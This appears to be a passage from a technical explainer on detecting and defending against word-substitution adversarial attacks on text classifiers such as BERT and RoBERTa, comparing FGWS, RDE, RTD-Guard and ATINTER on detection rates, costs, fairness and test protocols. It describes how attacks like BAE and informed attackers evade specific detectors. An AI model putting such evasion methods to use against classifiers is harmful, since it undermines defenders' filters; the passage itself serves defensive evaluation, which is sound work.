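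A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. The lowest detection rate on IMDb in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* was 33.6% when the false-positive rate was limited to 1% or 5%. If FGWS detected 33.6% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, it would flag 34 attacked reviews and 99 untouched ones, so about 25% of its alarms would be correct. It would miss 66 attacks instead of 24.

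### Rewrite, review or reject?

Silent rewriting means using the classifier's prediction for the rewritten text without flagging anyone. With RoBERTa on IMDb, rewriting every text lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points and recovered 34.4 points under PWWS. By the same break-even formula, the gain outweighs the loss once about 0.6% of texts carry an attack. On SST-2, rewriting lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and recovered 20.8, so the break-even rate is about 8%. Silent rewriting therefore suits long texts better than short ones, at least in these tests.

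It also affects fewer honest writers than flagging does. Its net accuracy loss on IMDb is 0.2 points, much smaller than flagging's false-positive rate of 9.3%, although some new mistakes are offset in the net figure by newly correct answers.

If the defender uses flags, the right response depends on p, the chance that a flagged text is an attack. Let A be the harm done by an attack that gets through, H the harm of rejecting an honest text, and R the cost of a review. If reviewers always decide correctly, the expected cost of each response is:

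- let the text through: p × A
- send it to review: R
- reject it: (1 − p) × H

The defender should let the text through, review it or reject it, depending on which has the lowest expected loss. If the probability p that the text is an attack is 8%, rejecting it is better than letting it through only if an attack does about 12 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. At 25%, the ratio falls to 3. Suppose the loss is 5 for an attack that gets through (A), 1 for a wrongful rejection (H) and 0.2 for a review (R). With p at 8%, the expected loss is 0.4 for letting the text through, 0.2 for review and 0.92 for rejection, so review is best. If R were 0.5, letting the text through would be best.

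Automatic rejection is therefore hard to justify on word frequencies alone when attacks are rare, but other evidence can change this. For example, if 20% of the messages from a certain group of new accounts contain attacks, about 67% of the messages that the same detector flags in that group will contain attacks, assuming it works equally well on them.

A defender can also combine the responses by silently rewriting every text and reviewing only those for which the classifier's confidence falls by a large amount. The rewriting may have undone an attack, or it may have removed genuine evidence, as when FGWS replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree". A reviewer can usually tell which happened by reading the original text.

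### Choosing the thresholds

The following procedure applies these calculations to a filter that rewrites rare words and can flag texts:

1. Estimate the attack rate by checking a random sample of incoming texts. The number of flags is a poor guide, because the detector above would flag 9.3% of texts with no attacks and 10.0% with an attack rate of 1%. Use a range if the estimate is uncertain.
2. Put a cost on each kind of mistake and on a review.
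3. Collect recent unattacked texts and make attacked versions of them. Alter only the categories that real attackers would want to change, and include attacks with a synonym list that the defence doesn't use. Keep some of the texts for a final test.
4. Try several frequency thresholds, and several confidence thresholds for each. Record the clean accuracy, robust accuracy, detection rate and false-positive rate of every combination.
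5. Calculate the expected cost of each combination at the low and high ends of the estimated attack rate. Prefer one that does reasonably well at both.
6. Compare the error rates for different groups of writers and subjects before making a final choice.
7. Run the final test, and repeat the measurements when the traffic or the attacks change.

Setting a threshold reliably for a low false-positive rate requires many texts. The FGWS experiments set their thresholds on 1,000 IMDb reviews and 872 SST-2 texts, so a 1% limit allowed about ten false positives in each set. A few unusual reviews could have shifted the threshold noticeably.

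The sixth step matters because an average can hide large differences between groups. If 95% of texts have a false-positive rate of 8% and the other 5% have a rate of 34%, the overall rate is 9.3%. The smaller group could be people who write in a dialect that is rare in the training set. FGWS would select more of their words for replacement and might choose substitutes with different meanings.

The defender should therefore measure false positives, clean accuracy after rewriting and detection separately for:

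- dialects and regional varieties
- subjects, especially those with many names or technical terms
- native and non-native writers

Each group needs enough texts for a precise estimate. If the measured rate is 9.3%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 100 texts and about 2 with 1,000. Asking volunteers for their language background is better than having a program guess it from their writing, since the program could make the same mistakes as the filter.

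If one group has a much higher error rate, the defender can add more of that group's texts to the frequency table, protect its common terms from rewriting, or raise the confidence threshold for everyone. Separate frequency tables for different subjects make sense because the subject is usually clear from the text or from where it was posted. Separate thresholds for dialects or non-native writers are riskier, because the defender would have to guess each writer's group and attackers could imitate the group with the most lenient threshold.

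## Testing the defence on attacks that avoid rare words

The detection rates for FGWS used so far come from attacks on an undefended classifier. Choosing common words doesn't help such an attack succeed, so it often inserts rare ones, which FGWS can replace.

An attacker who knows about the filter can keep searching until a text gets past it. FGWS detected 76.4% of PWWS's successful attacks on IMDb. If every altered text that fools the classifier independently had that same chance of being caught, an attacker with five such texts would have a 74% chance of getting at least one past the filter, and an attacker with ten would have a 93% chance. The real chances are probably lower because versions of the same review have a lot in common, but a detection rate measured on one attempt per text still overstates the protection.

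*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) defended image classifiers by moving altered images back towards the distribution seen in training, for much the same reason that FGWS replaces rare words. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this raised accuracy under the strongest attack tested from 32% to 70%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later reported that an attack designed for PixelDefend cut accuracy to 9%, and that adding PixelDefend to a robustly trained classifier gave no extra protection. In text, too, an attacker can train a program to make substitutions that stay close to the training distribution.

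### A test protocol

Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Retrain, Just Rewrite*, note that there is no established protocol for measuring the robustness of text classifiers. The following steps would make a test of a frequency-based defence more informative:

1. Tune the thresholds on one attack and test on others.
2. Include an attack that proposes words likely in their context, such as BAE, and one whose replacements are as common as the original words, such as BERT-Attack.
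3. Include an informed attacker who queries the whole system. A text that changes the label but triggers an alarm counts as a failed attack.
4. Publish the query budget, the substitution sets and the similarity thresholds. Report robust accuracy at several budgets, because a small budget makes any defence look better.
5. Have people read a sample of the successful attacks and judge whether the original label still applies. Report results with and without the texts that fail this check.
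6. Repeat the test with several samples of untouched texts.

The sixth step matters because the choice of sample can change the results. Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023) ran detectors on several random samples in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*. For some attacks on IMDb, changing the sample of untouched texts moved the false-positive rate by more than 30 percentage points.

The first step addresses a problem in the published FGWS results. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* tuned FGWS on the prioritised baseline, then tested it on that attack and three others. FGWS detected the prioritised baseline better than the other three attacks on both datasets, but so did DISP, so this attack may simply be easy to detect.

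*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, a benchmark from 2022, instead tuned the frequency threshold separately for each attack, using held-out examples of that attack. With RoBERTa, FGWS detected 92.1% of PWWS attacks on IMDb and 80.8% on SST-2, compared with 76.4% and 65.6% in the original experiments, at similar false-positive rates. The tuning may explain part of the difference, but the two teams also used different versions of the attack. In practice, a defender doesn't know which attack to tune for, so the lower rates are probably closer to what FGWS would achieve.

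### Allowing only equally common words

The researchers who developed FGWS asked whether it would work against attacks with a smaller frequency drop. In a preliminary experiment, they allowed each attack to replace a word only with an equally frequent one. This weakened the attacks considerably, which the researchers attribute to the attacks having fewer candidate replacements.

The result is some evidence for the defence. It suggests that attackers who draw on ordinary synonym lists must either use rare words, which FGWS may detect, or give up many of the synonyms available to them. A defence can be useful even if it only makes attacks harder.

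But the paper gives no figures for this experiment, and it doesn't report how many of the remaining attacks FGWS detected. Both numbers matter:

share of attacks that get through = success rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose an unrestricted attack succeeds in 90% of attempts and FGWS detects 75% of the successes, so about 23% of attempts get through. If the restricted attack succeeds in only 30% of attempts but FGWS detects 10% of the successes, 27% get through. The restricted attack would then be slightly more effective against the protected classifier, despite being much weaker against the unprotected one.

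An attack that avoids rare words has fewer candidate replacements, which would weaken it even if frequency had no effect. Researchers could separate the two effects by removing the same number of candidates at random instead. If that weakened the attacks just as much, common replacements would be no less effective than rare ones, and an attacker could compensate with a longer list of candidates.

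A language model can supply such a list, as it does for BERT-Attack. BERT-Attack's replacements are almost as common as the original words but seldom keep the meaning. It is still unknown how many common replacements remain after people reject those that change the meaning, and the preliminary experiment doesn't measure this.

### FGWS against BAE and a stricter TextFooler

The benchmark covers PWWS, TextFooler, BAE and a stricter version of TextFooler that uses the similarity limits from Morris and colleagues. The table shows how FGWS performed with BERT. The first number is the share of successful attacks FGWS detected at a false-positive rate of 10%. The second is the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random attacked text as more suspicious than a random untouched one.

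| Texts | PWWS | TextFooler | Stricter TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 88.2 / 90.8 | 84.6 / 87.1 | 72.6 / 78.4 | 62.1 / 70.9 |
| Yelp | 88.9 / 91.0 | 84.6 / 87.0 | 79.7 / 82.3 | 62.4 / 70.3 |
| AG News | 91.0 / 90.8 | 82.4 / 84.2 | 63.8 / 71.9 | 64.3 / 71.3 |
| SST-2 | 79.9 / 86.7 | 60.8 / 73.6 | – | 34.7 / 60.3 |

FGWS does best against PWWS, which also uses WordNet. It misses more than a third of BAE's attacks on the three collections of longer texts and about two thirds on SST-2. The results with RoBERTa follow the same pattern. The benchmark has no figure for the stricter TextFooler on SST-2 because the attack produced only about 80 successful texts there.

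A low detection rate matters less if the attack rarely succeeds. The next table combines the detection rates with the benchmark's attack success rates against BERT.

| Texts | Attack | Success rate | Successes missed by FGWS | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | PWWS | 97% | 12% | 11% |
| IMDb | TextFooler | 99% | 15% | 15% |
| IMDb | Stricter TextFooler | 11% | 27% | 3% |
| IMDb | BAE | 64% | 38% | 24% |
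| AG News | PWWS | 57% | 9% | 5% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 81% | 18% | 14% |
| AG News | Stricter TextFooler | 5% | 36% | 2% |
| AG News | BAE | 14% | 36% | 5% |

BAE is the most dangerous of the four attacks on IMDb, but on AG News TextFooler gets through almost three times as often as BAE. The stricter version of TextFooler is the least dangerous on both datasets. FGWS detects it much less reliably than the ordinary version, but the attack's limits rule out so many substitutions that it rarely fools the classifier.

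The benchmark paper explains the lower detection rates by saying that FGWS relies on rare words and that BAE and the stricter TextFooler are subtler. This may be true of the stricter TextFooler, but it fits less well with Hauser and colleagues' counts for BAE. They set almost the same similarity limit and found that BAE's replacements on AG News were very rare words, most of which FGWS should select for replacement.

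FGWS may be failing at the next step, where it has to find a common word with the original meaning. Suppose BAE changes "good food" to "rancid food". A common synonym for "rancid" might be "sour" or "bad", but it won't be "good", so the classifier's confidence in "negative" hardly falls and FGWS doesn't flag the text. The classifier is arguably right, because the text is now a complaint. Crowdworkers gave BAE's substitutions the lowest ratings for preserving meaning, which supports this explanation. Researchers could test it by checking how often FGWS selects BAE's words and what it replaces them with.

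The benchmark doesn't include BERT-Attack, which should be the hardest attack in Hauser and colleagues' comparison for a frequency table to detect.

### Rewriting under attacks on the whole system

Gupta and colleagues included ADFAR in their tests, a defence that detects suspicious texts and then rewrites them with a preference for replacing rare words. They did not limit the number of queries. The attacks also seem to have queried the defended system rather than the bare classifier, because the average number of queries changes with the defence.

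Gupta and colleagues' own method, ATINTER, doesn't use a frequency table. It trains T5, a Google model that turns one text into another, to rewrite texts. They ran TextFooler on the training texts and kept every intermediate version, so an attack with five substitutions produced five altered texts. T5 learned to turn each of these back into the original and to leave unaltered texts as they were. In one example, it changed "an already lean story boiled down to" back to "an already thin story boils down to".

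The table shows the share of correctly classified texts that an attack failed to flip, for BERT alone, with ADFAR and with ATINTER.

| Texts | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4.8 / 19.5 / 24.0 | 13.4 / 20.9 / 22.9 | 33.9 / 37.1 / 34.2 |
| MR | 10.7 / 17.5 / 21.1 | 18.7 / 23.0 / 26.4 | 38.4 / 31.4 / 38.6 |
| MNLI | 1.1 / 10.5 / 16.1 | 2.4 / 11.0 / 10.9 | 19.3 / 16.3 / 20.4 |
| AG News | 18.2 / 58.3 / 73.0 | 43.2 / 45.9 / 63.9 | 84.8 / 79.7 / 87.3 |

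Against BAE, ADFAR made BERT less robust on three of the four datasets, and ATINTER helped by at most 2.5 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues suggest that ATINTER does badly here because it was trained on TextFooler's attacks, which take replacements from word vectors instead of a language model, as BAE does. The same explanation could apply to ADFAR, whose detector was also trained on TextFooler's attacks.

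The TextFooler results are also far below those in ADFAR's own paper. Bao and colleagues reported that ADFAR raised accuracy under attack on SST-2 from 39.8% to 75.6%, while Gupta and colleagues measured a rise from 4.8% to 19.5%. The attack must have been stronger in the newer tests, since it reduced undefended BERT's accuracy much further. The gain from ADFAR shrank from about 36 points to about 15. ADFAR lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 to 5.4 points in the newer tests, compared with at most 1.4 in the original paper.

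ATINTER protects better when its rewriting model is larger. On SST-2, the average over five attacks rose from 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter T5 to 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter one, while clean accuracy stayed at about 92%. A rewriter trained on SST-2 also helped with AG News, where it raised the TextFooler figure from 18.2% to 30.8%, but it hardly helped with MNLI.

Gupta and colleagues did not test attacks designed to mislead the rewriter. They expect such attacks to be difficult because an attacker can't see the rewriter's scores. PixelDefend's developers also thought an attack on their complete system was impractical, but such expectations still need to be tested.

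### Judging a word by its sentence

Word and pair counts take in at most one neighbour at a time. A language model can take the whole preceding text into account when it estimates how likely each word is. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(word | all the words before it))

If every word in a text has a probability of 1 in 50, the text's perplexity is 50. Suppose an attacker replaces two words with ones that have a probability of 1 in 50,000, and the other probabilities stay the same. In a 20-word text the perplexity doubles to about 100, but in a 262-word review it rises only to 53. The perplexities of unaltered reviews differ by much more than that, so a few strange words are easy to miss in a long text.

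Perplexity also does poorly against attacks that choose fluent words. In the benchmark, perplexity from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, detected 75.7% of TextFooler's attacks on AG News but only 31.2% of BAE's. On IMDb the rates were 48.7% and 27.0%. Plain word counts did better in both cases, which is surprising because a language model captures much more about language. This is probably partly because FGWS also checks how the classifier's output changes when the text is rewritten, while perplexity measures only how odd the wording is.

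Other detectors check whether the vector that the classifier computes for a text lies where training texts usually lie. Using a simple distance for this magnifies small errors in directions where the training data hardly vary. RDE, the method introduced with the benchmark, reduces this problem in two steps. It first compresses each 768-number vector to 100 numbers that capture most of the variation. It then estimates the centre and spread of each category from a tightly grouped subset of the training texts, so that outliers don't distort the estimate. RDE treats a text as suspicious if its vector would be improbable in the category the classifier assigned to it.

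*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* reports that RDE had a higher AUC than FGWS, perplexity and a simpler density method in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. With BERT on Yelp, RDE detected 97.1% of BAE's attacks, FGWS 62.4% and the simpler density method 42.3%. FGWS detected more attacks than RDE in five combinations, all with PWWS. The largest gap was on SST-2 with BERT, where FGWS detected 79.9% and RDE 54.3%.

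Colombo and colleagues instead measure density by dividing the space of vectors with thousands of random flat boundaries and calculating how many training texts lie on the same side as the new text. A text near the centre shares its side with more training texts than one at the edge. This avoids dividing by the variation in each direction, which is error-prone. The method's AUC with BERT averaged 92.0% over three datasets and nine attacks, some of which change letters, compared with 76.1% for GPT-2's perplexity. But to detect 90% of the attacks, it had to flag 32% of the untouched texts. The experiments didn't include FGWS.

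Colombo and colleagues argue that their measure is safer because an attacker can't calculate gradients through it. This is limited reassurance, since many attacks need only the classifier's scores, not gradients.

RTD-Guard, from Zhu and colleagues, looks for words that don't fit their context. It relies on ELECTRA, a model whose training resembles the defender's task. During ELECTRA's training, a small language model replaces some words in ordinary sentences with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA learns to mark which words are replacements. RTD-Guard uses the finished model without further training:

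1. ELECTRA gives each word or word piece in the incoming text a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard hides the five with the highest probabilities.
3. The classifier labels the text before and after this change.
4. If the confidence in the first answer changes by more than about 30 percentage points, RTD-Guard flags the text.

In a news item about an email scam, TextFooler changed "its fraud squad chief was targeted" to "its hoax battalion leiter was targeted", and BERT's classification changed from science and technology to world news. RTD-Guard hid "hoax", "battalion" and part of "leiter", along with an earlier "chief" that the attack had not changed. BERT then classified the item correctly with 96% confidence.

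The last two steps closely resemble FGWS, so the methods differ mainly in how they find the suspicious words and what they do with them. Zhu and colleagues also tested three other versions, which deleted the words, replaced them with an "unknown" marker, or let a language model fill the gaps. On AG News, all four versions detected 95% to 100% of the attacks, so finding the right words seems to matter more than choosing good replacements. A defender could try hiding rare words instead of replacing them with common synonyms, which would avoid changes such as "wholeheartedly" to "disagree".

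The table shows detection rates with BERT at a false-positive rate of 10%, as listed by Zhu and colleagues.

| Texts | Attack | Perplexity | FGWS | RDE | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | PWWS | 33.3% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 98.1% |
| IMDb | TextFooler | 43.9% | 84.6% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
| IMDb | Stricter TextFooler | 24.6% | 72.6% | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| IMDb | BAE | 23.7% | 62.1% | 93.1% | 98.0% |
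| AG News | PWWS | 66.2% | 91.0% | 89.7% | 98.1% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 69.5% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| AG News | Stricter TextFooler | 31.4% | 64.1% | 92.2% | 100% |
| AG News | BAE | 23.0% | 65.0% | 89.6% | 98.1% |

RTD-Guard is clearly better than FGWS on these texts, and the gap is largest for the two attacks that FGWS handles worst. But Zhu and colleagues used the attacked texts from the 2022 benchmark, and their figures for FGWS are almost identical to the earlier ones. The table therefore doesn't independently confirm FGWS's weakness against BAE. They also left out SST-2, the collection on which FGWS and RDE did worst. The median SST-2 text has 16 words, so hiding five would remove almost a third of it.

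### Detectors with different weaknesses

The benchmark includes an attacker who knows about RDE and keeps changing the text until the classifier assigns high confidence to the wrong category. This makes the text's vector look more typical of that category. The table shows the AUC on IMDb under ordinary attacks and these stronger ones.

| Classifier | Attack | FGWS, ordinary | FGWS, stronger | RDE, ordinary | RDE, stronger |
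|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | TextFooler | 87.1% | 87.9% | 97.7% | 94.7% |
| RoBERTa | TextFooler | 88.0% | 90.5% | 98.6% | 92.9% |
| BERT | PWWS | 90.8% | 92.2% | 95.2% | 92.4% |
| RoBERTa | PWWS | 93.6% | 95.3% | 97.2% | 92.0% |

RDE got worse in every case and FGWS got slightly better. When the classifier is confident in a wrong answer, its confidence has more room to fall once FGWS undoes the substitutions, and the extra changes probably add more rare words. This doesn't show that FGWS resists informed attackers in general, because this attacker was trying to avoid a different detector. Zhu and colleagues didn't test an informed attacker, so RTD-Guard's high detection rates may have the same weakness as FGWS's.

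The result supports combining detectors with different weaknesses. An attacker who must evade both a density-based detector and a frequency-based one has fewer texts to choose from. But the combination also raises more false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 10% of untouched texts and the errors are independent, the two together flag 19%. Limiting each detector to 5% keeps the total below 10%, but each will then miss more attacks.

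### When plain counts remain a sensible choice

The methods also differ in how much access to the classifier they need and how long they take. WDR deletes one word at a time and records how the classifier's confidence changes, and GradMask uses gradients to choose which words to hide. Zhu and colleagues timed the detectors on the same 2,444 AG News texts, which BERT alone took 8.9 seconds to classify.

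| Detector | What it needs from the classifier | Classifier runs per text | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTD-Guard | Confidence scores | 2 | 35 s |
| RDE | Internal vectors and the training texts | 1 | 64 s |
| FGWS | Confidence scores | 2 | 78 s |
| Perplexity | Nothing | 0 | 123 s |
| GradMask | Gradients | 2 | 168 s |
| WDR | Confidence scores | One per word | 384 s |

FGWS took more than twice as long as RTD-Guard, even though counting words is supposed to need less computation. Much of that time could probably be avoided, because FGWS ignores context when it chooses a replacement. A defender can therefore work out the replacement for every word in advance and store the results in a dictionary. Most of the remaining time would then go to the two classifier runs, which take about 18 seconds for these texts. RTD-Guard needs those two runs as well as a 335-million-parameter ELECTRA model.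 With a 14-million-parameter version, it took 29 seconds in total and still detected 91% of BAE's attacks on AG News.

Gupta and colleagues measured 95 milliseconds per text for ATINTER, compared with 22 for SHIELD, a defence that retrains part of the classifier and adds no rewriting model.

On current evidence, RTD-Guard therefore looks like the better first choice for English texts if the defender can run ELECTRA. Plain word counts remain sensible when the defender has no graphics processor to spare or works in a language with no suitable model. Zhu and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both mention dependence on language as a limitation, whereas anyone with enough text in a language can build a frequency table. FGWS also needs a list of synonyms, which is harder to obtain for small languages, but hiding the rare words instead of replacing them would avoid that need.

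Counts are also easy to inspect. If a filter flags a message because "odoriferous" never occurs in the training set, a reviewer can check the table and add the missing word. The reviewer would find it much harder to explain why ELECTRA gave a word a high probability of being a replacement. Counts also work well against attackers who take their words from a thesaurus, as the PWWS results show.

These results come from small classifiers. The benchmark and the experiments by Colombo and colleagues cover BERT and RoBERTa, and even RTD-Guard, published in March 2026, was tested only with BERT. Zhu and colleagues leave large language models to future work, where their main interest is hidden instructions and false statements. The detection rates above therefore can't be carried over to a large language model used as a classifier. Fewer words are rare for such a model, so replacing rare words may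 achieve less. Some models also return only a label, so FGWS would have to check whether the label changes instead of measuring a fall in confidence. A defender using a large language model would need to run the protocol on it before relying on a frequency table.
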